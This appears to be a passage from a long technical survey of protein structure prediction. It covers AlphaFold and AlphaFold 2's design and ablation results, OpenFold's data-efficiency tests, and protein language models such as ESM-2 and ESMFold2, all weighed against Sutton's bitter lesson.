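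But the structured system can use the cheaper computation too. If the saving is constant, the plain system eventually reaches the structured system's current strength, but never overtakes it when both use the same amount of computation. Sutton's stronger claim, that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back, is true only if the structured system gains less from each doubling of computation, and so has a smaller b. Neither KataGo nor the Chessformer shows any sign of this, but testing it properly would mean training both kinds of system with widely varying amounts of computation.

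## What did AlphaFold 2 build in, and which parts mattered?

The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in CASP in 2018, used a neural network to predict the distances between residues and a second program to find a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 replaced these two stages with a single network that goes from related sequences to atom positions. DeepMind designed many of the network's layers around facts about evolution and geometry. Removing these parts one at a time mostly lowered accuracy by a few points. Removing two parts that could largely compensate for each other lowered it much further.

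### Distances first, shape second

*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 system. Its network was convolutional because the developers treated the table of distances between residues as an image. For each pair of residues in a 64-by-64 patch, the network gave a probability for each of 64 distance ranges. The network had 220 residual blocks and 21 million parameters, according to the review *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*.

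The second stage used these probabilities to score any proposed shape:

V = − Σ log P_ij(d_ij)

Here d_ij is the distance between residues i and j in the proposed shape, and P_ij is the probability the network assigned to that distance. Suppose the network assigned a pair a probability of 0.5 at 8 ångströms and 0.05 at 15 ångströms. The pair then adds 0.69 to V if the shape puts them 8 ångströms apart, and 3.00 if it puts them 15 apart. The program started from a rough shape and adjusted the angles along the chain, step by step, to make V smaller.

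The developers added a term for the angles and another, from the established modelling program Rosetta, to keep atoms from overlapping. The distances mattered far more than either of these terms. Without the distances, the average TM-score fell from about 0.64 to 0.27, while leaving out either of the other terms barely changed it.

In the 2018 test, this system reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of the 43 hardest domains, those with no clear relative of known structure. (A domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit.) The next best group did so on 14. But the two stages could not be trained together, so errors in the fitted shape could not be used to correct the network that predicted the distances.

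### Why related sequences reveal contacts

Both versions of AlphaFold rely on the multiple sequence alignment (MSA), which lines up related proteins from many organisms so that matching positions share a column. According to *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026), these columns contain information about shape because residues that touch tend to change together over millions of years. A mutation in one can spoil the contact, and natural selection then favours a second mutation that restores it.

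The invented alignment below shows three positions in four organisms. K stands for lysine, which is positively charged, and E for glutamate, which is negatively charged, so the two attract each other.

| Organism | Position 12 | Position 47 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | E | K |
| 2 | K | E | E |
| 3 | E | K | K |
| 4 | E | K | E |

Positions 12 and 47 always have opposite charges, so they probably touch, even though they are 35 residues apart along the chain. Positions 12 and 80 show every combination once, as they would if they varied independently. In practice, four sequences are too few to support either conclusion. Closely related organisms also share many mutations because they inherited them, so a method needs many varied sequences to tell contact from common descent.

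The first AlphaFold took correlations like these as precomputed input features, but AlphaFold 2 has to learn to extract useful information from the alignment itself.

### Two linked tables

AlphaFold 2 builds the alignment by running standard search programs on several sequence databases. DeepMind's team assembled one of these, the Big Fantastic Database, from 2.2 billion sequences in about 66 million families. The system also searches for known structures of related proteins, called templates, and uses up to four.

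The main part of the network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks that revise two tables. The first has a row for each sequence in the alignment and a column for each residue. The second, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues. Apart from any template information, each entry initially contains only the types of the two amino acids and their separation along the chain, with separations above 32 residues counted as 32. This cap builds in the assumption that the exact separation doesn't matter once it is large.

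Each block passes information from the alignment to the pairs by multiplying columns. If K counts as +1 and E as −1 in the example above, the products for positions 12 and 47 are −1 in all four organisms, so their average is −1. For positions 12 and 80, the products are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which average 0. People chose only to have the network compare columns. The real network multiplies lists of learned numbers instead of charges, so training determines which properties of the amino acids it compares.

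Information also flows from the pair table back to the alignment. When the network uses attention to relate the residues within each sequence, the pair table adds a bias to the attention scores, much as the Chessformer's bias does for chess squares. Residues already represented as linked can then draw more information from each other. AlphaFold 2 can therefore reprocess the alignment using a partly formed structure, whereas the first AlphaFold's correlations were fixed before its network ran.

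An extra training task teaches the network to use the alignment. The training program hides or changes random letters in the alignment, and the network has to restore them. Language models learn from the same task. Jumper and colleagues chose this task so that the network would learn how positions vary together "without hardcoding a particular correlation statistic".

### What a third residue adds

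The entries in the pair table have to describe one object in three-dimensional space, so they cannot vary freely. For any three residues i, j and k, the distances obey the triangle inequality:

|d_ik − d_jk| ≤ d_ij ≤ d_ik + d_jk

Suppose residues 12 and 47 are 6 ångströms apart, and 47 and 80 are 7 apart. Residues 12 and 80 must then be between 1 and 13 ångströms apart, regardless of the alignment. A fourth residue can narrow the range. If residue 95 is 25 ångströms from residue 12 and 14 from residue 80, then 12 and 80 are at least 11 apart, so the range narrows to between 11 and 13.

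AlphaFold 2's triangle updates let each pair draw on other pairs in this way. In simplified form, one of them computes

u_ij = Σ a_ik × b_jk

where the sum runs over every third residue k, and a and b are lists of numbers that the network calculates from the entries for the pairs (i, k) and (j, k). The network then uses u_ij to revise the entry for i and j. Another kind of triangle update uses attention: the entry for i and j gathers information from other pairs that include i or j, and the pair that completes each triangle biases the attention scores.

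Neither operation enforces the inequality, so the network could still produce three distances that no triangle can have, and it has to learn not to during training. AlQuraishi (2021), a biologist who reviewed DeepMind's paper before publication, considers this one of its main lessons. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, he notes that other groups, including his own, had tried to enforce such constraints mathematically, while DeepMind made it easy for related pairs to exchange information and left the rest to training. Sutton's advice against building in beliefs about space applies equally to both approaches, but DeepMind's leaves far more for the network to learn.

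The updates take a lot of computation. A protein of L residues has about L² pairs, and each pair has about L possible third residues, so the computation grows as L³, and doubling the length multiplies it by eight. The times below are for one model on one V100 graphics processor and exclude the search for related sequences.

| Residues | Pairs | Triples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 66 thousand | 17 million | 0.6 minutes |
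| 384 | 147 thousand | 57 million | 1.1 minutes |
| 2,500 | 6.25 million | 15.6 billion | 2.1 hours |

Between the last two rows, the number of triples grows 276-fold and the time about 115-fold, probably because other parts of the network grow more slowly. This growth is still steep enough that the network is trained only on fragments of proteins, first 256 residues long and later 384. It can nonetheless predict the structures of much longer chains. After the 2020 test, it correctly arranged the domains of one with 2,180 residues.

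### From tables to atoms

The structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It represents each residue as a rigid triangle of three backbone atoms, with a position and an orientation. This builds in the chemical fact that the geometry of those three atoms hardly varies. All the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module moves them into place over eight rounds of adjustment.

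The residues of a protein form a chain, but AlphaFold 2's structure module does not enforce this. The triangles that represent neighbouring residues can drift apart, and they often do while the module adjusts their positions. If the chain had to stay intact, turning one residue would move every residue after it, and the network could not correct different parts independently. A late stage of training penalises broken bonds, and a conventional physics program repairs the remaining faults after the prediction, which makes the chemistry valid but does not improve the measured accuracy.

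In each round, the residues exchange information through invariant point attention, or IPA. It extends the attention score of an ordinary transformer:

e_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij − γ ‖T_i(p_i) − T_j(r_j)‖²

The first term is the usual one, and b_ij comes from the pair table. For the last term, the network computes a point p_i relative to residue i and a point r_j relative to residue j. T_i and T_j convert these into positions in the whole protein, and γ is a learned weight. Suppose p_i lies 5 ångströms in front of residue i, and r_j is the centre of residue j. The last term is 0 if residue j is at that spot, and it lowers the score by 16γ if residue j is 4 ångströms away. The real module uses several such points.

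Rotating or moving the whole protein leaves the distance between the two points unchanged, because both points move with it. IPA therefore builds in the fact that a protein's shape does not depend on its position or orientation. The last term can only lower a score, so IPA also favours residues that are close together in space.

The main training target uses the same idea. The frame-aligned point error, or FAPE, places the predicted structure over the experimental one so that a single residue matches in position and orientation, and then measures how far every atom is from its true place. It repeats this for every residue and averages the results:

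FAPE = average over k and i of min(c, ‖S_k(x_i) − S*_k(x*_i)‖)

S_k(x_i) is the position of atom i relative to residue k in the prediction, the starred terms are the corresponding positions in the experimental structure, and c caps large errors. If the network gets both halves of a protein right but the angle between them wrong, most comparisons within each half still give small errors, and the cap limits the penalty for the rest.

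FAPE also trains the network to produce proteins with the correct handedness. Real proteins come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Both forms have the same distances between atoms, so a training target based on distances alone would score them the same.

### Going round again, and learning from predictions

After the structure module finishes, AlphaFold 2 feeds the output back into the start of the network and runs again, up to three more times. This technique, called recycling, lets a network of fixed size do more computation on the same problem, and it encodes no fact about proteins. Jumper and colleagues followed the predictions through the 192 blocks of all four passes. The correct structure of LmrP, a protein with two domains, appeared within the first few blocks, but the network rearranged the pieces of ORF8, a protein of the COVID-19 virus, through nearly all of them before it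 reached a good structure.

More computation did not always help. In 2020 DeepMind also ran the main part of the network repeatedly with different random selections of sequences from the alignment, but later found that this made almost no difference to accuracy. Dropping the repeated runs made predictions eight times faster.

The last ingredient, self-distillation, addresses the shortage of experimental structures. DeepMind trained a first model, used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences that had no experimental structure, and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a second network from scratch, drawing 75 per cent of the examples from these predictions and 25 per cent from experiments. For the predicted structures, the second network received reduced alignments, so it had to reproduce the first model's predictions from less information.

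This resembles self-play, except that nothing like the rules of chess exists to check a predicted structure. The only filter was the first model's estimate of its own accuracy. Such estimates are informative but imperfect. On new structures, the final system's confidence correlated with its true accuracy at 0.76.

### The 2020 result

In CASP14, the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's median error in alpha-carbon positions was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, over the 87 domains that Jumper and colleagues analysed. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. In the assessors' overall ranking, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the second group 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025).

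The accuracy largely carried over to proteins outside the contest. On 3,144 newly published chains without a close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other kinds of chain.

Training one AlphaFold 2 model took 128 TPU cores about 11 days, which is not an extraordinary amount of computation, and AlQuraishi credits careful engineering with making brute force unnecessary. An academic group soon came close to matching AlphaFold 2 with far fewer resources. Of the several designs it tried based on related ideas, the best was a network with three linked tracks, for the sequence, the distances and the coordinates (*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*). This suggests that the general plan mattered more than DeepMind's exact layers.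 But that network also had protein geometry built in, so we can't tell from it how a plainer one would have done.

### Taking the parts out

Jumper and colleagues trained versions of AlphaFold 2 with one or two components missing and compared them with a baseline, the average of three complete networks trained without self-distillation. They tested each version on the 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 recent chains with little resemblance to known structures. The table lists the changes roughly from the smallest loss of accuracy to the largest.

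| Component removed | Replacement | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | None | Proteins |
| Distance prediction as an extra training target | None | Proteins |
| The alignment itself | Frequencies for pairs of positions | Proteins |
| IPA | Coordinates computed directly | Geometry |
| Restoring hidden letters in the alignment | None | Generic |
| Recycling | None | Generic |
| Triangle updates, pair bias and gating | Ordinary attention along rows and columns | Geometry |
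| Training the Evoformer on errors in the final structure | Extra training targets only | Generic |
| IPA and recycling together | Coordinates computed directly, one pass | Both |

The published graph gives no exact values, but its scale allows rough estimates. On the CASP14 domains, most single removals lowered accuracy by a few GDT points, and the double removal lowered it by well over 10. Self-distillation was the only change that raised accuracy above the baseline.

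Removing IPA had little effect, which surprised many readers because it was the most elaborate geometric component. The review *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* (2022) credits AlphaFold 2's gain in accuracy partly to this kind of built-in symmetry, which "frees the network from having to learn" how rotations work. The experiment gives that explanation little support, because the network did almost as well without IPA, when it had to pick an orientation for the whole protein and calculate coordinates from the table row for the target sequence.

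AlQuraishi interprets the result of removing both IPA and recycling as a sign that they do the same job, refining a rough structure, and that the network can manage with either one. He is more impressed by IPA, because its eight small layers seemed to make up for the loss of three extra passes through all 48 blocks. One of his readers objected that removing recycling alone had clearly lowered accuracy. Removing recycling did lower accuracy more than removing IPA, which supports the objection, but removing both lowered it much more than removing either one alone.

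Removing one part at a time can therefore understate what each part contributes, because it measures only what the part adds when all the others are present. The deletion of Stockfish's old evaluation function had the same limitation. To measure the total contribution of the built-in geometry, DeepMind would have had to remove all of it at once.

The triangle updates are the geometric component most likely to matter on its own, because removing them caused one of the largest drops in accuracy. But that version also lacked the bias from the pair table and the gates that control how much information each layer passes on, so it's unknown how much of the drop came from losing the triangle updates. Jumper and colleagues also report that networks with only one of the two kinds of triangle update still produced accurate structures, though having both was better, so passing information around triangles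 seems to matter more than the particular formula.

The single change in the table that lowered accuracy most was to stop using errors in the final structure to train the Evoformer. The Evoformer then had to learn from predicting distances and restoring hidden letters, much as the first AlphaFold's network had learned from predicting distances and the angles along the chain. Training a whole system on its final output is a standard deep learning principle that Sutton would endorse, and it isn't specific to proteins.

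All of these versions used related sequences in some form, since even the one in the third row kept a summary of the alignment. A separate test measured the effect of searching fewer sequence databases. Removing the Big Fantastic Database lowered the mean GDT by 0.4, and removing MGnify, a database of DNA sampled from the environment, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

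This pattern fits a threshold that Jumper and colleagues found. Accuracy drops sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and improves little beyond about 100. They suggest that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can then refine the details without it. AlQuraishi points out that removing IPA and recycling reduced accuracy most when the alignment was small, which suggests that these parts matter most when evolutionary information is scarce. Later systems replaced the alignment with a protein language model, and AlphaFold 3 dropped the structure module.

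### How few structures are enough?

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without the code to train it. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the system with the same architecture and trained it. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data, reports that their version scored a mean GDT of 73.8 on 90 domains from the 2022 round of CASP, against 74.6 for the original. Their version learned partly from structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted, so it was not wholly independent.

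The researchers then trained OpenFold on much smaller sets, without predicted structures. They measured accuracy with the local distance difference test (lDDT), which scores from 0 to 1 how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. OpenFold peaked at 0.83 when trained on the full set of about 132,000 structures. With 10,000 chains chosen at random, under 8 per cent of the total, it passed 0.81. With only 1,000, it reached 0.64.

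The first AlphaFold won the 2018 contest with a median lDDT of 0.62, so Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new architecture made AlphaFold 2 "100× more data efficient than its predecessor". That figure is probably too high. It is based on the first AlphaFold having trained on over 100,000 chains, but *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* gives 29,427 proteins and *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* gives about 29,000, which would make the gain about 29-fold. The scores for OpenFold and the first AlphaFold also come from different sets of proteins, and OpenFold could search newer and larger sequence databases. Matching the first AlphaFold with 1,000 structures is still a large improvement.

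A network may also learn more easily from a few examples of many kinds of protein than from many examples of a few kinds. To test this, the researchers used CATH, which classifies protein domains. Its broadest level, the class, depends on whether a domain consists mainly of helices (spiral stretches of chain) or sheets (stretches lying side by side). Below that, 42 architectures group domains by how these pieces are arranged, and 1,385 topologies also consider how the chain connects them. The researchers set some categories aside for testing, trained networks on a share of the rest, and scored every network on the same set of recent proteins.

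| Share of remaining categories in training | lDDT, by topology | lDDT, by architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Variety in the training data mattered, since a network trained on about 6,400 chains from 10 per cent of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. But a network trained almost entirely on helices still scored 0.69, and one trained almost entirely on sheets scored 0.71. The helix-trained network put the sheets of one protein in roughly the right place, though too imprecisely for a standard program to recognise them as sheets.

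Ahdritz and colleagues infer that the network learns mostly from local patterns rather than whole folds. OpenFold's training supports this inference. At an early point, its predictions scored above 50 GDT for ten-residue fragments but below 10 for whole proteins, and the whole-protein scores caught up later.

The AlphaFold 2 architecture has a limited ability to generalise. Some proteins can take more than one shape, and Bryant and Noé retrained the architecture, as CFold, on a set of structures that left out the alternatives. CFold predicted 57 per cent of the missing shapes correctly. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that these successes involved small or moderate changes, and that CFold consistently failed on proteins that refold part of the chain into a different structure.

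OpenFold found, somewhat unexpectedly, that training depended on how the cap on errors in FAPE was applied. DeepMind's procedure applied the cap to every protein in 90 per cent of training batches. Of five OpenFold runs that followed this procedure, two learned late and one never did. When the researchers applied the cap to about 90 per cent of the proteins within each batch, all 15 runs learned quickly. This detail of the training schedule, which contains no protein knowledge, could make more difference than most of the components that DeepMind removed.

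The small training sets contained fewer structures, but every version of OpenFold still received full alignments drawn from billions of sequences. Ahdritz and colleagues note that early methods could infer contacts from such alignments without any experimental structures. The 1,000-chain network therefore had to learn how to interpret evolutionary evidence that was already in its input. It is unknown whether the design would save as much data on molecules that lack this evidence.

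It is also unclear how much of the saving in training data comes from protein-specific design. AlphaFold 2 introduced the triangles and IPA, but it also made generic improvements over its predecessor by using attention and training the whole system together. Separating their effects would require training a plain transformer on the same 1,000 chains with the same alignments, which the OpenFold experiments did not include.

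## Can a protein language model replace the alignment of related sequences?

A protein language model can replace the alignment when a structure predictor runs, but with some loss of accuracy on single proteins. ESMFold2, which the biomedical research institute Biohub released in May 2026, scored 0.85 lDDT on single proteins from their sequences alone and 0.89 when it also received alignments. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.89 with alignments, according to *Biological Molecules as Language*. ESMFold2 still depends on evolutionary evidence, but its language model learned this once, from 2.8 billion protein sequences during training, so it doesn't have to search for related sequences for every protein as AlphaFold 2 does.

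Replacing the alignment with a language model brings protein prediction closer to the conditions Sutton describes. Known sequences far outnumber experimental structures, and a network can learn from a sequence even when nobody has determined the protein's structure.

### Learning to fill in hidden amino acids

A protein language model is a transformer trained on protein sequences alone. The training program hides some of the amino acids in each sequence, and the network assigns a probability to each of the 20 possible amino acids at every hidden position. Training reduces

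loss = − Σ log p(x_i | visible residues)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions and x_i is the amino acid that belongs at position i. AlphaFold 2 had a similar extra task, but its network could look at the related sequences in the alignment. A language model sees one sequence at a time.

For example, the program might hide residue 67 of ubiquitin, a protein of 76 residues. The network would then receive the rest of the chain, with K-E-S-T-?-H-L-V-L-R around the hidden residue. The correct answer is leucine. The probabilities below are invented.

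| Amino acid | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Leucine | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Isoleucine | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Valine | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| The other 17 together | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| **Loss** | **2.41** | **0.51** |

Leucine, isoleucine and valine all repel water, so they suit residue 67, which lies in the interior of the folded protein. Residue 67 sits beside residue 5, a valine near the other end of the chain. Touching residues tend to change together, so residue 5 helps predict residue 67. The network can learn to use this relationship without any information about which residues touch.

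### Reading contacts from attention

During training, some of the network's attention heads come to give large weights to pairs of residues that touch. To read this information out, researchers train a very small model, called a probe, on the weights. In simplified form, the probe computes

P(contact between i and j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w_h a_h,ij)))

where a_h,ij is the attention that head h gives to the pair, and b and the w's are numbers fitted to known structures. Suppose there are two heads, with weights of 6 and 4, and b is −4. A pair with attention of 0.7 and 0.2 gets a total of 1.0 and a contact probability of 0.73. A pair with 0.1 from both heads gets −3.0 and a probability of 0.05.

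Biohub trained its probe on only 20 proteins and then tested it on 20,775 others, according to slides by Seungwoo Yoo of KAIST on Biohub's preprint, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*. The probe could hardly have learned to predict contacts from so few examples alone, so most of the information must already have been in the attention weights.

The test counts only long-range contacts, between residues at least 24 positions apart in the chain. For a protein of L residues, the score is the fraction of the L pairs rated most likely by the probe that are in contact. Ubiquitin has 76 residues, so if 57 of its top 76 pairs were true contacts, the score would be 0.75.

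A structure predictor can use the language model's embeddings as well as its attention weights. An embedding is a list of numbers for one residue that also reflects the rest of the sequence. ESMFold and ESMFold2 both build structures from embeddings.

### What ESMFold replaced and what it kept

At Meta, Lin, Akin and colleagues trained ESM-2, a family of protein language models ranging from 8 million to 15 billion parameters (*Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, 2023). ESM-2 was trained on about 65 million sequences, according to *GeoEPred*, a later paper that uses the model.

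Lin and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well each network filled in hidden residues. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per hidden residue, so it is 20 for a network that guesses at random among 20 amino acids and 1 for a perfect network. The smallest ESM-2 reached 10.45 and the largest 6.37. The networks with lower perplexity also gave more accurate structures, although the training task contained no structures.

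ESMFold, the structure predictor built on ESM-2, dropped the alignment search but kept much of AlphaFold 2. ESM-2's embeddings go into a "folding trunk" of 48 blocks, a simplified version of AlphaFold 2's Evoformer. Because the input is a single sequence, the trunk omits attention down the columns of an alignment, but it keeps the pair representation and the triangle updates. AlphaFold 2's structure module then turns the result into coordinates. The trunk and structure module were trained on experimental structures and on millions of structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

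Lin and colleagues compared ESMFold's average TM-scores with those of AlphaFold 2 and the academic three-track network RoseTTAFold on the 2020 CASP targets and on recent proteins from CAMEO. CAMEO tests automatic predictors every week on structures about to be published.

| System | Input | CAMEO | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| RoseTTAFold | Alignment | 0.82 | 0.81 |
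| ESMFold | One sequence | 0.83 | 0.68 |

ESMFold was close to AlphaFold 2 on CAMEO but far behind on the harder CASP14 targets. When AlphaFold 2 also received only one sequence, it did much worse than ESMFold, so ESM-2 evidently supplied much of what an alignment normally provides.

ESMFold was also much faster than AlphaFold 2. It predicted the structure of a 384-residue protein in 14.2 seconds on a V100 graphics processor, about a sixth of the time a single AlphaFold 2 model took, and was up to about 60 times faster for short proteins. These figures exclude AlphaFold 2's search for related sequences, which can take more than ten minutes. This speed allowed Lin and colleagues to predict 617 million structures in about two weeks on roughly 2,000 graphics processors and publish them as the ESM Metagenomic Atlas. Metagenomic sequences come from DNA collected in soil, seawater and other environments,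 usually from organisms that nobody has grown in a laboratory. About 225 million of the predictions were high-confidence.

ESMFold's specialised layers may matter less than its place in the field's history suggests. *Calpha* (2026) describes a general-purpose language model that also predicts protein structures, and compares it with ESMFold on recent proteins. ESMFold did better on FoldBench, a newer benchmark, and on targets from the 2024 CASP round, but there was no clear difference on CAMEO proteins from 2025.

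### Has the model learned how proteins fold?

In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested whether ESM-2 had learned the physics of protein folding and concluded that it had not. A predictor that needs only one sequence might seem to have learned that physics, because a protein folds without any information about its evolutionary relatives.

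Their first argument comes from earlier results, in which ESM-2 did better on proteins when its training data contained more sequences similar to them, regardless of model size. Physics works the same way for a protein with no relatives. But a model could have learned some physics and still do better on familiar families, so this result is stronger evidence against a full grasp of folding than against a partial one.

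Zhang and colleagues then predicted structures for 18 isoforms, variants of a protein that come from the same gene. The change in each isoform cuts into a folded part of the protein, so many of them probably cannot fold. One isoform of myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of the usual helices. ESMFold still placed the rest of the chain an average of 0.81 ångströms from its position in complete myoglobin. This exposes water-repelling residues that the missing helices would have covered, which is unlikely in a real protein. OmegaFold, another language-model predictor, made the same mistake, and so did AlphaFold 2, with an average of 0.49 ångströms. The predictors generally gave these structures high confidence scores.

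The isoform test is better evidence about the complete predictors than about the language model. All three predictors learned to produce structures mainly from proteins that fold, so they had little chance to learn what an unfolded chain looks like. To examine ESM-2 directly, Zhang and colleagues needed a method without training on structures.

The categorical Jacobian method changes each residue to each of the 20 amino acids in turn and records how the network's predictions change at every position. Ubiquitin has 76 residues, so this produces 76 × 20 = 1,520 versions of the sequence, each with 1,520 output scores, or about 2.3 million numbers. The method then condenses the 400 numbers for each pair of positions into one score. If replacing the valine at position 5 strongly alters the prediction at position 67, the pair gets a high score and the two residues probably touch.

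A much older approach gets the same kind of table by fitting a linear model to an alignment. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 1,431 proteins, taking the L/2 highest-scoring long-range pairs from each.

| Method | Trained on known contacts? | Share of pairs that touch |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model of an alignment | No | 0.67 |
| ESM-2, categorical Jacobian | No | 0.80 |
| ESM-2, trained contact predictor | Yes | 0.87 |

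The tables from ESM-2 and the linear model often looked very similar, which suggests that ESM-2 stores the kind of statistics that other methods extract from alignments. ESM-2 also did better than the linear model, possibly because it can estimate every combination of amino acids, including those an alignment gives no information about because they never occur in it.

These results left open whether ESM-2 stores a separate set of statistics for each protein family or smaller patterns that several families share. To find out, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two segments of 11 residues that touch in the folded structure, then revealed more of the chain until ESM-2 predicted the contact. Revealing the residues next to the segments was 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing residues at random. If ESM-2 had to recognise the whole family, residues from anywhere in the protein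 should have helped about equally.

The prediction often appeared abruptly. In SusD, a protein that binds starch, two helices touch although their centres are 196 residues apart. ESM-2 predicted none of this contact when given 13 neighbouring residues beside each segment, but all of it when given 14. One extra residue restored over half the contact in 64 per cent of the segment pairs that were more than 100 residues apart and whose contacts ESM-2 recovered.

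Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 recognises pairs of sequence motifs, short stretches that tend to occur together, and has memorised how their residues vary with one another. This is more flexible than memorising whole proteins, because a new protein can combine familiar motifs. Their conclusion fits the evidence from OpenFold that AlphaFold 2's architecture learns mostly from local patterns. It also explains the isoform errors, because removing part of a protein leaves most of its motifs intact.

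*Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that these models learn which amino acids are likely in a given context, which is different from working out how a set of sequences descended from common ancestors.

Biohub (2026) makes a much stronger claim for its newer model, describing it as a "world model" that has internalised the rules of protein function. Its evidence is a set of small proteins designed with ESMFold2 to attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88 per cent of the compact designs attached to their targets, as did 15 to 29 per cent of those based on antibodies. The successful designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so the model was not just retrieving known binders. But new combinations of familiar motifs could also look unlike any known sequence, so the designs don't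 show that the model learned physics. Zhang and colleagues' tests don't settle the question for the newer model either, because they examined its predecessor, ESM-2.

### Do larger models keep improving?

Zhang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 for their tests because it performed about as well as the 15-billion-parameter version. The match between ESM-2's statistics and those of the linear model also stopped improving somewhere between 150 million and 3 billion parameters.

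Yoo's slides on the Biohub preprint blame the shortage of training data. The successor to ESM-2, called ESM Cambrian or ESMC, trained on about 2.8 billion sequences:

- about 156 million from UniRef, a general protein database;
- about 621 million from MGnify, which collects environmental sequences;
- about 2 billion from the metagenomic database of the Joint Genome Institute in the United States.

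ESMC comes in three sizes, with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. Yoo reports that the precision of its contact predictions kept rising with model size and training computation, and that each tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount of precision.

A shortage of data is a plausible explanation for the earlier plateau. The largest ESM-2 model had about 230 parameters for every training sequence, while the largest ESMC model has about two. But the developers may have changed more than the data between the two families, so a proper test would train the same networks on both data sets. The new data were also much more varied, since over 90 per cent came from environmental samples.

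Biohub's *Biomolecular Structure Prediction With ESMFold2* reports the same kind of straight-line relationship between the language model's training computation and the accuracy of the final structures. Biohub measured this on its own system, and the line cannot continue forever because the accuracy scores have a maximum. The result does show that ESM-2's plateau was not a fixed limit on what protein language models can contribute.

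The improvement required much more computation. According to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, training the largest model took 2.37 × 10^23 operations. AlphaFold 2's 128 TPU cores could have performed at most about 7.5 × 10^21 in 11 days, so ESMC needed at least 30 times as much computation, not counting any training on structures. The review *Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) describes this as moving much of the work from building alignments to large-scale training in advance.

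Training the model is worthwhile for anyone who wants enough predictions. Biohub used the system to predict 1.1 billion structures. Spread over that many, the computation used to train ESMC comes to about 2 × 10^14 operations per structure, or roughly two seconds of work for a V100 GPU at full speed. A laboratory interested in ten proteins would save little computation by training such a model itself, but it can download this one for free.

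### How ESMFold2 works

ESMFold2 turns ESMC's embeddings into atom positions and, unlike ESMFold, can also handle DNA, RNA and small molecules. The language model itself stays fixed while the rest of the system trains. The preprint's architecture, as Yoo and Tamarind Bio's *Use ESMFold2 Online* summarise it, works as follows:

1. ESMC reads the sequence. The system takes the embeddings from all of its layers, combines them with learned weights and turns them into a pair representation. If the user supplies an alignment, a separate set of layers adds information from that.
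2. A folding trunk revises the pair representation. It uses triangle multiplication, the sum over third residues from AlphaFold 2, but no attention.
3. The trunk runs repeatedly on its own output, much like AlphaFold 2's recycling. In Biohub's tests, ten passes worked best.
4. A diffusion model, a network that produces an output by removing noise in steps, starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them into position. AlphaFold 3 uses a similar component.
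5. The system can produce several structures for the same input and rank them by its own estimates of their accuracy.

The language model is generic apart from its data, but the folding trunk has a domain-specific design. Biohub simplified AlphaFold 2's geometric design but kept a triangle update, the part that had looked most important in DeepMind's removal tests.

ESMFold2 also learned from AlphaFold 2's predictions. Its training data included structures from the AlphaFold database as well as the Protein Data Bank, according to the model card, Biohub's *ESMFold2*. AlphaFold 2 used alignments to make those predictions, so ESMFold2 is partly a distillation of AlphaFold and depends indirectly on alignments, as a footnote in Latent Space's *ESM* points out. Stockfish depends on Leela in a similar way.

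The same Latent Space article, which introduces an interview with Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, presents ESMFold2 as an example of the bitter lesson in protein research. It argues that alignments are an inductive bias that hurts generalisation, and that an ordinary transformer with enough varied data can beat specialised models such as AlphaFold 3. Yoo similarly compares alignments to the hand-designed image features that deep learning replaced in computer vision. The comparison fits the alignment step, because people decided what evidence to collect and how to arrange it. But it doesn't fit all of ESMFold2, which uses an ordinary transformer for the embeddings and still relies on a specialised network to build the structure.

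### Biohub's results and outside tests

Biohub tested ESMFold2 on FoldBench, which covers single molecules and several kinds of complex. For complexes, the usual measure is DockQ, which scores how closely the contact surface between two molecules matches the experimental one. The pass rate is the share of predictions above a set threshold. *Biological Molecules as Language* and Tamarind Bio report these figures from Biohub's tests:

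| Task | Measure | ESMFold2, no alignment | ESMFold2, alignment | AlphaFold 3, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | lDDT | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Antibody and target | DockQ pass rate | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| Protein and DNA | DockQ pass rate | 80% | 79% | 82% |

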